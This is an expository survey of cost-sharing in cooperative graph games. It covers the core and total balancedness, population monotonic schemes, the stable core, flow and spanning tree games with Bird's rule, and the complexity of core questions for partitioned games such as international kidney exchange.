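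- In the vertex cover game, the edges of the ring need k + 1 vertices. Any two neighbouring edges pay at most 1, so the whole ring pays at most k + 1/2.
- In the matching game, take a shortest odd ring. No other edge joins two of its vertices, since that would create a shorter odd ring. Its players can form only k teams, but the conditions for neighbouring pairs require a total of at least k + 1/2.

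### An asymmetry between packing and covering

The matching and vertex cover games come from the same matrix and are totally balanced on the same graphs, but this equivalence does not hold for every matrix. Deng and colleagues compare the packing and covering games on any matrix of 0s and 1s when all values and prices are 1. If the covering game is totally balanced, so is the packing game. If the packing game is totally balanced, the covering game has a nonempty core but is not always totally balanced.

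The argument used for perfect graphs also proves the first statement. Take any coalition in the covering game, and let players leave one at a time as long as the cost does not fall. When this process stops, any further departure would lower the cost by at least 1, so in a core allocation each remaining player pays at least 1. No column can cover two of these players, because a column costs only 1. The remaining rows therefore have no player of the packing game in common, and their number equals the coalition's cost. A packing can use all of these rows, and by duality no fractional packing of the coalition's rows is larger.

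For the second statement, suppose the grand coalition in the packing game earns r, and one of the r rows it uses needs p players.

1. Suppose the others could still earn r whichever of these p players left. There would then be p packings of r rows, each avoiding a different one of the p players.
2. Using all these packings and the original row at level 1/p would respect every player's limit and earn r + 1/p. This is impossible, because the core is nonempty and the relaxation therefore has value r.
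3. So the departure of some player lowers the value to r − 1. In the covering game, buy that player's column, which serves every row that needs the player, and repeat the argument for the remaining rows.

This process serves every row with r columns. No cheaper cover exists, so the covering relaxation has a whole-number optimum.

The covering game may still not be totally balanced. Suppose each of three club members can earn 1 alone, and each pair can also earn 1. The matrix has a column for each member and six rows, one for each member and one for each pair. In the packing game, a coalition earns 1 per member, so paying each member 1 is a core allocation for every coalition. In the covering game, the players are the rows. Together they need all three columns, and charging each single-member row 1 and each pair row nothing is a core allocation. But the three pair rows by themselves form the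 vertex cover game on a triangle, which has an empty core.

The asymmetry arises because any set of rows can be a coalition in the covering game, whereas a coalition in the packing game is a set of columns and can use every row its members can fill. A coalition of club members that can use the pair rows can therefore also use the single-member rows.

### Schemes for growing coalitions

In a totally balanced game, a player may still pay more in a large coalition's core allocation than in a smaller one's, and so have a reason to keep newcomers out. In 1990, Sprumont introduced population monotonic allocation schemes, which remove this reason by dividing the cost of every coalition among its members so that nobody pays more when the coalition grows. Each division is then in the core of that coalition's game, because any smaller group within it pays at most what it would pay alone.

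Vertex cover games on bipartite graphs do not always have such a scheme. Let edges 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a path in that order. The only core allocation for {1,2,3} charges 1 each to edges 1 and 3, and the only one for {2,3,4} charges 1 each to edges 2 and 4. Edges 2 and 3 would therefore each have to pay at least 1 in the coalition {2,3}, but one vertex covers both, so their total cost is only 1.

Xiao, Fang and Du (2020) prove in *Population Monotonic Allocation Schemes for Vertex Cover Games* that a scheme exists exactly when the graph contains no triangle, no ring of four and no path with four edges. Each connected piece is then a star, or two stars with an edge between their centres. The connecting edge, which they call a free rider, pays 1 if none of its neighbouring edges is in the coalition, and otherwise nothing. The other edges at each centre share a cost of 1 equally. On the path a–b–c–d,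 bc is the free rider, and ab and cd each pay 1 in every coalition they join.

Schemes whose charges are all 0 or 1 correspond to stable matchings. If each vertex ranks its edges, a matching is stable when every edge outside it shares a vertex with a matching edge that this vertex ranks higher. Gale and Shapley's 1962 algorithm finds a stable matching in any bipartite graph. Xiao and colleagues show that each 0–1 scheme comes from exactly one system of rankings in which free riders come last. In every coalition, the scheme charges 1 to each edge in the stable matching and 0 to the others.

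A star with four edges has 24 such schemes, one for each ranking of the edges at its centre. The highest-ranked edge present pays the whole cost, and its charge drops to zero when a higher-ranked edge joins. The set of all schemes also has more than 48 corners with fractional charges. Writing out a complete scheme takes exponential time because every coalition needs an allocation, but Gale and Shapley's algorithm quickly finds the charges for any one coalition.

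In *Monotonic stable solutions for minimum coloring games*, Hamers, Miquel and Norde (2011) prove that a colouring game has a scheme exactly when no four players induce a path or two separate edges. When two players in a coalition of three conflict and the third conflicts with neither, the only core allocation charges the first two 1 each and the third nothing. On the path a–b–c–d, player a must therefore pay 1 in {a,b,d}, and d must pay 1 in {a,c,d}. Each would then have to pay at least 1 in {a,d}, although they can share a colour. The same argument rules out two separate edges.

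*Population Monotonicity in Matching Games* (2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a matching game to have a way of dividing earnings in which nobody's share falls as a coalition grows. If every team earns 1, only graphs whose connected components are stars meet the condition. The path a-b-c-d fails because c gets nothing in {a,b,c} and b gets nothing in {b,c,d}, so both would have to get nothing in {b,c}, which earns 1.

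### Submodular costs

A cost game is submodular, or concave, if the cost a player adds never rises as the coalition grows. Sprumont proved that every submodular game has a population monotonic scheme. One such scheme fixes an order of the players and charges each member of a coalition the cost they add to the members before them. When someone joins, the set of members before each existing member stays the same or grows, so no existing member's charge rises.

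Okamoto proves that a colouring game is submodular exactly when the players fall into groups such that two players conflict if and only if they belong to different groups. The cost of a coalition is then the number of groups represented in it, and the Shapley value divides a cost of 1 equally within each group. When the choir, chess club and reading group rent a hall, the choir is one group and the two clubs are the other, so the choir pays 1 and each club pays 1/2. On any other graph, some players a and b conflict while a third player c conflicts with neither. Adding b to {c} then costs nothing, but adding b to {a,c} costs 1, so the game is not submodular.

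| Property | Vertex cover game | Colouring game |
|---|---|---|
| Nonempty core | a largest matching and a smallest vertex cover have the same size | the relaxation has a whole-number optimal solution |
| Totally balanced | the graph is bipartite | the graph is perfect |
| Population monotonic scheme | each connected piece is a star or two stars with joined centres | no four players induce a path or two separate edges |
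| Submodular | each connected piece is a star | players conflict exactly when they are in different groups |

Each property in the table implies the ones above it. On the path a–b–c–d, the vertex cover game has a population monotonic scheme but is not submodular, while the colouring game is totally balanced but has no such scheme.

Hamers, Horozoglu and colleagues (2022) extend the last three conditions to games where players need several colours each. *On the properties of weighted minimum colouring games* shows that each property holds for all whole-number requirements on exactly the same graphs as before. It also shows that every graph has some requirements for which its game is totally balanced. For instance, if each player on the ring of five needs two colours, five colours are enough, and charging each player 1 is a core allocation.

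### The core as a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set

Every allocation outside the core has a blocking coalition, but there may be no core allocation that all its members prefer. Whether the core is stable in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense depends on whether such an allocation exists. In a cost game, allocation x dominates allocation y if the members of some coalition all pay less under x and their payments under x still cover the coalition's cost. A set of allocations is stable if none of them dominates another and every other allocation in which nobody pays more than their cost alone is dominated by one in the set.

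A stable set can exist even when the core is empty. For the tennis club, *On core stability, vital coalitions, and extendability* (Shellshear and Sudhölter, 2009) gives a stable set in which player 3 always receives 1/4 and the other two divide the remaining 3/4 in any way.

Core allocations never dominate one another, so the core is stable exactly when it dominates every allocation outside it. Gillies showed in 1959 that this is possible only if each player pays their full stand-alone cost in at least one core allocation. Suppose player k never does. Take a core allocation x in which k pays as much as possible, and shift a small amount from every other player's charge to k's. The new allocation is outside the core, but no core allocation z dominates it. In any objecting coalition, the other members would pay less under z than under x and k would pay no more, so the coalition's payments would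 not cover its cost.

The vertex cover game on the path fails this condition, because bc would pay 1 alone but pays 0 in the only core allocation, (1, 0, 1). If the players propose (0.9, 0.2, 0.9), edges ab and bc can block it, since together they would pay 1.1 but could pay 1 on their own. But ab would pay more in the core allocation than in the proposal, and bc alone cannot cover its cost of 1 by paying 0. The core is therefore not stable.

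For vertex cover games with a nonempty core, the condition is also sufficient. An edge is charged 1 in some core allocation exactly when it belongs to a maximum matching, so Fang and colleagues state that the core is stable if and only if every edge belongs to a maximum matching. If an allocation is outside the core, the edges with positive charges at some vertex are charged more than 1 in total. For each of these edges, take a maximum matching that contains it, and average these matchings with weights proportional to the edges' charges. In the average, these edges are charged exactly 1 in total, and each is charged less than before.

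On a ring of four edges, for example, the charges (1, 1/2, 0, 1/2) make the first two edges pay 3/2 together. Giving the matching {1,3} weight 2/3 and {2,4} weight 1/3 produces the core allocation (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3), under which the first two edges each pay less.

Fang and colleagues assume from the start that the core is nonempty, so this result is not a condition for nonemptiness. Chen and colleagues cite it as one in their review of earlier work, writing that a core allocation exists "if and only if every edge belongs to a maximum matching". Their own first example, the path a–b–c–d, contradicts this, because its core is nonempty although its middle edge is in no maximum matching. The condition is not sufficient either, since every edge of the triangle is a maximum matching and the core is empty. The phrase "core stability" is easy to misread because Chen and colleagues call any core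 allocation "core-stable".

Gillies's condition is also sufficient in several other families of games with nonempty cores.

- In a colouring game, Shellshear and Sudhölter prove that the core is stable exactly when each player pays 1 in some core allocation. The eight transmitters fail this test because they always pay 1/2. On a perfect graph, the condition is that every vertex belongs to a maximum clique, as *Core Stability of Minimum Coloring Games* had already shown.
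- In a dominating set game on a graph with a balanced neighbourhood matrix, Kong and colleagues prove that every vertex must belong to a maximum 2-packing. A 2-packing is a set of vertices no two of which a single site could serve.
- In a matching game, each player must receive 0 in some core allocation. For an assignment game, this means that no player could earn more with someone else than their pair earns in a best matching, and that players left unmatched could earn nothing with anyone.

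A stronger property is extendability, where every core allocation of a smaller coalition's game is part of a core allocation for everyone. Kikuta and Shapley proved that extendability implies a stable core. Fang and colleagues showed that vertex cover games on bipartite graphs are extendable exactly when every matching is part of a maximum matching.

The vertex cover game on a ring of six edges has a stable core but is not extendable. Two opposite edges by themselves pay 1 each, but in every core allocation for the whole ring they pay only 1 in total. Fang and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for extendability in vertex cover games on bipartite graphs, but for colouring games the problem is coNP-complete.

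## Flow and spanning tree games

In a flow game, each player owns one directed arc with a capacity, and a coalition earns the largest flow that its arcs can carry from the source to the sink. Flow games are totally balanced on every network, unlike colouring games, which are totally balanced only on perfect graphs.

### Paying the arcs of a minimum cut

If the vertices are divided into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other, the arcs from the source's group to the sink's group form a cut. Every flow has to cross it, so no flow exceeds the cut's total capacity. By Ford and Fulkerson's max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest capacity of any cut.

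To find a core allocation, take a minimum cut C, pay each arc in C its capacity, and pay the other arcs nothing.

1. The payments add up to the capacity of C, which equals v(N).
2. If only the arcs of a coalition S remain, the arcs in both C and S still form a cut between the same two groups. Hence v(S) is at most their total capacity.
3. That capacity is exactly what S receives, so x(S) ≥ v(S).

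Deng and colleagues give this proof for unit capacities, but their 1997 report has the inequality in step 2 backwards. In the earlier network, where two parallel links lead into a relay station and one link leads out, the outgoing link is a minimum cut, so its owner receives the full 1.

Removing arcs from a network leaves another network, so the same proof gives every coalition a core allocation of its own.

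When all capacities are 1, the core consists of exactly the weighted averages of minimum cuts. Each minimum cut satisfies the core inequalities, so any weighted average of them does too. For the converse, take any core allocation and treat each arc's share as its length. The arcs of any route form a coalition worth 1, so every route has length at least 1. Draw r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and let U be the set of vertices at distance less than r from the source. The arcs that leave U form a cut. An arc can increase the distance from the source by at most its own length, so it belongs to this cut with probability at most its share. The shares sum to v(N), so the average size of the cut is at most v(N). No cut has fewer than v(N) arcs, so the random cut is a minimum cut with probability 1, and each arc's probability equals its share.

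With other capacities, the core can be larger. Suppose a pipe of capacity 2 runs from the source to a relay station, and two pipes of capacity 1 run from there to the sink. Each pipe has a different owner. The minimum cuts are the large pipe alone and the two small pipes together, so every average of them pays the owners of the small pipes equally. But paying 1 to the large pipe's owner, 1 to one small pipe's owner and nothing to the other is also in the core, because the large pipe's owner and the unpaid owner can earn only 1 together, which they already receive. If two people each owned half of the large pipe's capacity, one of them would receive at most 1/2 and could do better with the unpaid owner.

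Owen showed that for games based on linear programs, optimal dual solutions give core allocations. Kalai and Zemel (1982), in *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games*, identify a special class of flow problems in which every core allocation arises this way. With unit capacities, one shortest-route calculation is enough to check whether an allocation is in the core, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games*, cite a proof that this check is NP-hard for flow games in general.

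Some networks also have public arcs, which any coalition may use. For unit capacities, Borm and colleagues report that the core of such a game is nonempty exactly when some minimum cut contains no public arc. In the relay network, the single link is the only minimum cut. If it becomes public, the owner of either parallel link can earn 1 alone, but the two together can earn only 1, so the core is empty.

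With public arcs, one can also treat vertex owners as arc owners. Fang, Li and colleagues split each vertex into an entrance and an exit, joined by an arc that the vertex's owner controls, and make all the original arcs public. If no original arc runs directly from the source to the sink, one can replace any public arc in a minimum cut with an owned arc at one of its ends. Some minimum cut therefore contains only owned arcs, so the core is nonempty.

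### Every nonnegative totally balanced game is a flow game

Kalai and Zemel (1982), in *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow*, proved that if a player may own several arcs, flow games are exactly the nonnegative totally balanced games. Their proof uses additive games, in which a coalition's worth is the sum of fixed amounts contributed by its members. Every totally balanced game is the minimum of finitely many additive games (restated in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games*, 2018).

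1. For each coalition T, take a core allocation of the game restricted to T. Let each member of T contribute their share, and let everyone else contribute v(N).
2. In this additive game, T is worth exactly v(T). No coalition S is worth less than v(S). If S lies inside T, this is a core condition. Otherwise S has a member who contributes v(N), and no coalition can earn more than that.
3. The smallest value that S has in any of these additive games is therefore v(S).
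4. Build a chain of stations from the source to the sink, with one stage for each additive game. In each stage, give every player a pipe whose capacity is that player's contribution. The flow of a coalition is limited by its narrowest stage, so it equals v(S).

Suppose that three players earn 0 alone, 1 in pairs and 2 all together. Three stages are enough for this game. In each stage, a different player has no pipe and the other two each have one pipe of capacity 1. A single player has no pipe in one of the stages, so they earn 0. A pair has only one pipe in two of the stages, so it earns 1. All three players together have two pipes in every stage, so they earn 2.

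The general construction needs 2ⁿ − 1 stages with n pipes each, or about 32 billion pipes for thirty players. No construction can avoid exponential growth for all games. The 2ⁿ − 1 values of some totally balanced games can all vary independently within a small range, but a network with m pipes has only m capacities to adjust. There are finitely many ways to arrange m pipes and assign their owners, so if m is less than 2ⁿ − 1, these networks cannot produce every game in that range.

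The theorem therefore has few implications for computation. Deng and colleagues point out that such conversions take time and space exponential in the number of players, so core questions may be easy in one model and hard in another.

The class of games becomes larger still if some arcs need the consent of several players. In an example by Borm and colleagues, player 1 controls an arc of capacity 10 from the source to a middle station. Players 1 and 2 jointly control an arc of capacity 3 from there to the sink, and players 1 and 3 jointly control another of capacity 6. These last two arcs form the minimum cut, and the players who control each one can divide its capacity among themselves. If players 1 and 2 take 1 and 2, and players 1 and 3 take 3 each, the result is the core allocation (4, 2, 3).

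With joint control, every nonnegative game with a nonempty core is the game of some network. Some of these games are not totally balanced. In the tennis club with Shapley and Shubik's fourth player, for example, the original three members have no core allocation by themselves.

### Bird's rule for spanning trees

In the spanning tree game, a coalition pays for the cheapest tree that connects its members to the supply vertex without using other players' vertices. No player owns the supply vertex.

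Borm and colleagues give an example with three players. Links from the supply vertex cost 10 to player 1, 12 to player 2 and 10 to player 3. Between the players, link 1–2 costs 6, link 2–3 costs 5 and link 1–3 costs 8. One cheapest tree runs from the supply vertex to 1, then 2, then 3, and costs 21 in total.

Under Bird's rule, each player pays for the first link on their path in the tree to the supply vertex. Player 1 therefore pays 10, player 2 pays 6 and player 3 pays 5. Another tree of the same cost runs from the supply vertex to player 3, then to player 2 and player 1. With this tree, player 1 pays 6, player 2 pays 5 and player 3 pays 10.

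| | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the coalition | 10 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Charges (10, 6, 5) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 15 | 11 | 21 |
| Charges (6, 5, 10) | 6 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 21 |

Neither allocation charges any coalition more than its own cost. To prove this in general, let x be the charges under Bird's rule and let S be any coalition.

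1. Build the cheapest tree for S, at a cost of c(S).
2. For each player outside S, add the link that this player pays for under Bird's rule. These links cost x(N∖S) in total.
3. The result connects everyone. An outsider can follow the added links towards the supply vertex until reaching either the supply vertex itself or a member of S, whose own tree leads the rest of the way.
4. A network that connects everyone costs at least c(N), so c(S) + x(N∖S) ≥ c(N) = x(N). Subtracting x(N∖S) gives c(S) ≥ x(S).

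The proof also works when players own several vertices and pay for the first link from each.

Bird's rule gives only a small part of the core. In the example, the core is a pentagon, and the two Bird allocations are corners of it. Player 2 pays 5 or 6 under the rule, but anything from 3 to 10 across the core.

The rule can also charge a player more when a link gets cheaper. If the link from the supply vertex to player 1 costs 10.01, the unique cheapest tree goes through player 3, and player 1 pays 6. If the price falls to 9.99, the cheapest tree uses this link, and player 1 pays 9.99. In *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games*, Dvořák, Kakatelis and Knop mention later rules by Dutta and Kar and by Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga that stay in the core and are monotone in the costs.

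### Why checking an allocation is hard

Checking whether a given allocation is in the core of a minimum-cost spanning tree game is much harder than applying Bird's rule. Faigle, Kern and colleagues (1997) proved that deciding whether a blocking coalition exists is NP-complete, so checking core membership is coNP-complete.

A coalition may want to include players for their location as well as their payments. Some members pay more than their own links cost, and this surplus can pay for connections through other players. Choosing the best connecting players can be a hard covering problem.

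Faigle and colleagues' construction starts from the problem of covering a set exactly with given triples, and Dvořák and colleagues adapt it to vertex covers. Given a graph F with m edges, they build a network that has a blocking coalition exactly when F has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. Two of the network's players are called the hub and the gate, and only the gate has a link to the supply vertex.

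| Player | Charge | Available links |
|---|---|---|
| one for each edge of F | 2k + 4 | to the players for its two ends, at k + 2 each |
| one for each vertex of F | k | to the hub at k, or to the gate at k + 1 |
| the hub | 0 | to the gate at k + 1 |
| the gate | 0 | to the supply vertex at m(k + 2) − (k + 1) |

Each edge player pays k + 2 more than the cost of one link. Together, these surpluses exactly cover the gate's link to the supply vertex and the hub's link to the gate, which costs k + 1. The vertex players pay for their own links to the hub. The charges therefore add up to the cost of the cheapest tree.

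A coalition without the hub saves k + 1, but each of its vertex players must connect directly to the gate, which costs 1 more than that player's charge. To block, the coalition must include every edge player, since leaving one out loses a surplus of k + 2, more than the saving. Every edge player needs a neighbour in the coalition, so the coalition's vertex players must form a vertex cover. If the cover has at most k vertices, the extra costs are smaller than the saving and the coalition blocks.

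For example, let F be a triangle and k = 2. Each edge player pays 8 and each vertex player pays 2, for a total of 30. The gate, two vertex players and the three edge players together pay 28, but they could connect themselves for 9 + 6 + 12 = 27, so the allocation is not in the core. If k = 1, the charges and prices change so that the same coalition pays 20, the same as it would pay alone, and the allocation is in the core.

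### Which networks make checking easier

Dvořák and colleagues show that the problem stays hard under several restrictions on the network. If F is planar, meaning it can be drawn without crossing edges, then removing the hub and the gate leaves a planar network. Finding a smallest vertex cover is hard even on planar graphs, so checking core membership is hard even on networks that become planar when two vertices are removed.

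Testing core membership is also hard on networks that can be drawn so that each link crosses at most one other. To obtain such a network, one can place extra players with charge 0 along the links, between the crossings, and divide each link's price among its pieces. One can also limit every player to three links by replacing each player who has more with a small tree of players joined by free links. For planar networks, the hardness proof covers only a version of the problem in which the charges need not add up to the total cost, so it does not settle whether testing core membership is hard.

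The problem remains hard even if every link costs 0 or 1 and every charge is 0 or 1, or if every link costs 1 and every charge is 0 or 2. It becomes trivial if every link costs 1 and no charge exceeds 1, because a coalition needs as many links as it has members.

Checking is much easier when only a few players pay anything. For each group of paying players, an algorithm can find the cheapest tree that links them to the supply vertex, possibly through players who pay nothing, and compare its cost with what the group pays. With ten paying players, there are at most 1,024 groups, whatever the size of the network. Finding each tree is a Steiner tree problem, which is hard in general, but known algorithms solve it quickly when there are few vertices to connect. With p paying players, the total running time is a polynomial in the size of the network multiplied by a factor that grows slightly faster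 than 3ᵖ.

If the available links form a tree, checking for a blocking coalition takes linear time. The algorithm starts with a player at the end of a branch. If this player's charge is greater than the price of their link, the difference is added to their neighbour's charge. The player is then removed, and the process repeats. A blocking coalition exists exactly when a positive amount reaches the supply vertex.

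A similar method works on networks of small treewidth. The algorithm processes the network using small sets of vertices that separate one part from the rest. For each set, it records which vertices the coalition includes, which of them are already connected, and the largest surplus of charges over costs so far. The method helps only when most pairs of players have no usable link. If any two players can build a link at a reasonable price, the treewidth is as large as the number of players.

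### Travelling salesman games

In a travelling salesman game, a coalition pays for a tour instead of a tree. Its cost is the length of the shortest tour that starts at a home vertex owned by no player, visits all its members and returns. Attaching each outsider to a coalition's tour by one link does not produce a larger tour, so the proof of Bird's rule fails. The core can be empty.

Borm and colleagues present a six-player example by Tamir. Its costs fit a network of roads of length 1. These roads connect home to players 2, 3 and 4, player 2 to 1, player 3 to 6, and player 4 to 5. They also connect players 1, 5 and 6 to one another. The players thus form three pairs, {1,2}, {3,6} and {4,5}, each on its own branch from home.

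Any two pairs lie on a ring of five roads, so their tour costs 5. A tour of all six players costs 8. It cannot cost 7, because a tour of that cost would visit every vertex once and have to use all three roads at home. In a core allocation, any two pairs pay at most 5, which leaves at least 3 for the remaining pair. The three pairs would then pay at least 9 in total, but the tour costs only 8, so the core is empty.

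The smallest traveling salesman games with an empty core have six players when travel costs the same in both directions and a direct trip is never more expensive than a detour. Earlier results showed that games with three or four players always have a core allocation, and *A note on the 5-person traveling salesman game* (1993) proved the same for five. If costs depend on the direction of travel, the core can be empty with only four players. The core can also be empty when costs are straight-line distances in the plane, as *On Approximately Fair Cost Allocation in Euclidean TSP Games* (1998) shows.

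*Traveling salesman games* (1992) also studies a version in which the salesman visits players in a fixed order, skipping anyone outside the coalition. If that order gives a shortest tour for all players, the core is nonempty under mild conditions. In Tamir's example, the order 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3 gives a shortest tour. The salesman must then visit the coalition {1,2,3,6} in the order 6, 1, 2, 3, which costs 7 instead of 5. Players 4 and 5 therefore must pay only 1 between them, and the three pairs' minimum payments add up to 7, less than the total cost of 8.

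## Owners with several vertices or edges

In an international kidney exchange, the players are countries, and each has many vertices in the graph. A patient with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Two such patient–donor pairs can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other pair's patient. If every pair is a vertex and an edge joins any two pairs that can swap, the best set of swaps is a largest matching. Several groups of countries have begun to merge their pools of pairs: the Czech Republic with Austria, the three Scandinavian countries with one another, and Spain with Portugal and Italy.

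Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2023), in *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange*, let each country own a set of vertices. A coalition's value is the maximum size or total weight of a matching in the subgraph induced by its members' vertices. They consider only two-way swaps. Cycles of three or more pairs could help more patients, but finding the best set of exchanges is NP-hard even with cycles of at most three pairs. The operations in a cycle must also take place at the same time, so some countries allow only two-way swaps.

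Chen and colleagues define partitioned games in the same way for vertex cover, dominating set and spanning tree. Each player owns a set of edges in the vertex cover game and a set of vertices in the others.

### What happens when owners merge

In one matching example, the graph is the path a–b–c–d. Player 1 owns a, player 2 owns b, and player 3 owns c and d. Player 3 can earn 1 alone, players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, and all three can earn 2. In a core allocation, player 3 therefore gets exactly 1, and players 1 and 2 can split the other 1 in any way.

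Chen and colleagues also describe a dominating set game with an empty core, in which three players own two vertices each. The costs they give arise, for example, on a graph where each player owns a town and a village. The three towns are all adjacent, and each town is also adjacent to its own village and the next player's village. Any two players can serve their four places from one town, but all three players together need two sites because no town reaches all three villages. In a core allocation, each pair would pay at most 1, so the three players would pay at most 3/2 in total, which is less than the cost of 2.

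A game with a core allocation still has one after owners merge. Suppose x is in the core when each vertex has its own player, and let each new owner take the sum of the shares of their vertices. The total stays the same. Any coalition of new owners controls a set of vertices that was already a coalition in the old game, with the same value and the same total share, so it still cannot block the allocation.

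The converse fails, because merging owners can make an empty core nonempty. In the tennis club's triangle, the core is empty when three people own one corner each. If one person owns two corners, that owner can earn 1 alone and the owner of the third corner adds nothing, so (1, 0) is a core allocation. Merging removes coalitions that could object, such as those containing only one of the two corners.

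Merging players can also create core allocations that don't correspond to any in the original game. If any two of four players can team up to earn 1, the only core allocation gives each player 1/2. After players 1 and 2 merge, the merged owner still gets 1, but players 3 and 4 can divide the other 1 in any way. Before the merger, player 3 could object to a small share by offering to team up with player 1 alone, which is no longer possible.

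### Two complexity classes above NP

For vertex cover and domination, the core questions of partitioned games go beyond both NP and coNP. The question "Is the smallest vertex cover of this graph exactly 7?" combines two NP questions. The answer must be yes to whether a cover of size 7 exists and no to whether a cover of size 6 exists. The class DP consists of the questions of this form.

The class Θ₂ᵖ contains DP. It consists of the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can settle with a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input size, where each query goes to an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. One example is whether a given vertex belongs to some smallest vertex cover. The algorithm finds the size k of a smallest cover by binary search, which takes ten queries for a graph with 1,000 vertices. One more query determines whether some cover of size k contains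 the given vertex. Most researchers expect Θ₂ᵖ to be strictly larger than DP, and DP to be strictly larger than NP.

### Checking an allocation with one player

If a single player owns the whole graph, there are no other coalitions and an allocation is one number. It is in the core exactly when it equals the size of a smallest vertex cover or dominating set, so checking it requires solving the optimization problem exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that core membership is DP-complete even in this case.

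Their proof starts from the problem of deciding, given two logical formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. For domination, each formula is represented by a graph much like the one in the proof for single-vertex players, with a triangle for each variable and a vertex for each clause. If the formulas have n₁ and n₂ variables and are satisfiable, their graphs need n₁ and n₂ sites, respectively. An extra vertex, adjacent to everything except the dummies, ensures that an unsatisfiable formula needs exactly one more site. The full construction uses one copy of the first graph and two copies of the second.

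| First formula | Second formula | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | n₁ + 2n₂ + 2 |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | n₁ + 2n₂ |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | n₁ + 2n₂ + 1 |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | n₁ + 2n₂ + 3 |

A charge of n₁ + 2n₂ + 2 is therefore in the core only in the case on the first line. If there were only one copy of the second graph, the first and third lines would have the same total.

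Core membership remains DP-complete even if each player owns at most seven edges in the vertex cover game or at most four vertices in the dominating set game. In the proof for the dominating set game, the clause owners' vertices form a ring with one more player attached. If any clause owner stays out of the coalition, serving the extra player requires an additional site. If all of them join, the ring can serve the extra player without an additional site, but only by leaving one vertex per clause for the variable owners to serve. The variable owners can serve these vertices only if the formula is satisfiable.

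Deciding whether an allocation is in the core is in DP for any number of players. An allocation is in the core exactly when the graph has a cover no larger than the total charge and no coalition has a cover smaller than what its members pay. Checking the first condition is in NP, and checking the second is in coNP.

### Deciding whether a core allocation exists

When each player owns one edge, it is easy to decide whether a vertex cover game has a core allocation by comparing the largest matching with the smallest cover. This test relies on small coalitions, such as the owners of the edges at one vertex. In a partitioned game, those owners may also hold other edges, which they must bring into any coalition they join. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a core allocation exists is then Θ₂ᵖ-complete for both vertex cover and domination games.

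To show that the question is in Θ₂ᵖ, they find the optimal cost k by binary search and then use one more query to ask whether the core is empty. (Their proof for vertex cover searches over the number of players, which must be a slip, since even one player can face a cost close to the number of vertices.) The last query is allowed only if an empty core has a short proof once k is known. They get this proof from the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

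1. Start with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is large enough to contain every solution.
2. Test its centre. If the centre satisfies every inequality, it is a solution.
3. Otherwise, pick an inequality that the centre violates. All solutions lie on one side of a plane through the centre, and a smaller ellipsoid contains that whole half.
4. Repeat with the smaller ellipsoid. After polynomially many rounds, either some centre is a solution or the ellipsoid is too small to contain one.

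The method needs only one violated inequality per round, so it never has to list all the coalitions. For the core of a vertex cover game, each centre is a proposed allocation. When k is known, it is easy to check whether the allocation has the right total. If the total is right, some coalition blocks the allocation, and a small cover for that coalition proves this. The complete record of proposals, blocking coalitions and covers has polynomial length, and anyone can rerun the method by taking the violated inequalities from the record instead of searching for them.

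The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives a simpler proof of the same fact. As shown earlier, if the core of a game with n players is empty, at most n weighted coalitions are enough to prove it. A cover for each of these coalitions gives an upper bound on their total weighted cost, and the core is empty if this bound is below k. This was difficult in vertex cover games because nobody knows a short proof that the optimum is at least k, but here the binary search has already established that.

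The hardness proof uses the problem of deciding whether a given vertex p of a graph G belongs to some smallest vertex cover. The proof adds two vertices, q and r, that form a triangle with p. Player 4 owns every edge of G, and players 1, 2 and 3 own the edges pq, pr and qr respectively. Let k be the size of a smallest vertex cover of G.

- Suppose some smallest cover contains p. Adding q covers the triangle as well, so the total cost is k + 1. Charging player 4 the amount k, player 3 the amount 1 and the other two nothing is a core allocation.
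- Suppose no smallest cover contains p. The total cost is then k + 2. Player 4 pays at most k, so the triangle's owners must pay at least 2. But any two of them need only one vertex and pay at most 1, so all three pay at most 3/2, and the core is empty.

For example, if G is a path of three vertices, its only smallest cover is the middle vertex. Attaching the triangle at that vertex gives a total cost of 2 and a nonempty core, while attaching it at an end gives a total cost of 3 and an empty core.

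Deciding whether the vertex cover game has a core allocation is Θ₂ᵖ-hard even with four players. With one or two players, a core allocation always exists because joining together never raises the players' total cost. The proof leaves the case of three players open. The same hardness result holds for the dominating set game with four players. Both games are also hard when each player owns at most nine edges or vertices. When each player owns one vertex, core existence in the dominating set game is NP-complete, so larger holdings make both games harder, but the increase is much greater for vertex cover.

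Finding an allocation is still NP-hard under the weaker requirement that no single owner pays more than they would alone. Reducing every owner's stand-alone cost by the same factor meets this requirement, but choosing the factor requires knowing the exact optimum, because the allocated costs must add up to it.

### Spanning trees and matchings

In both games, any coalition's value or cost is quick to compute, but searching through the coalitions is hard. A spanning tree game always has a core allocation, however the owners divide the vertices, because Bird's rule gives one even when owners have several vertices. Checking whether a given allocation is in the core is coNP-complete even when each player owns one vertex.

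For matching, Benedek and colleagues show that all the core questions are easy if nobody owns more than two vertices. If owners can have three, core membership is coNP-complete and core existence is coNP-hard, even when all edges have the same weight. Chen and colleagues show, again by the ellipsoid method, that core existence is in coNP. This also follows from the general result that core existence is in coNP whenever coalition values are quick to compute.

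| Partitioned game | Core existence | Core membership |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | Θ₂ᵖ-complete, even with four owners or at most nine edges each | DP-complete, even with one owner or at most seven edges each |
| Dominating set | Θ₂ᵖ-complete, even with four owners or at most nine vertices each | DP-complete, even with one owner or at most four vertices each |
| Spanning tree | always nonempty | coNP-complete, even with one vertex each |
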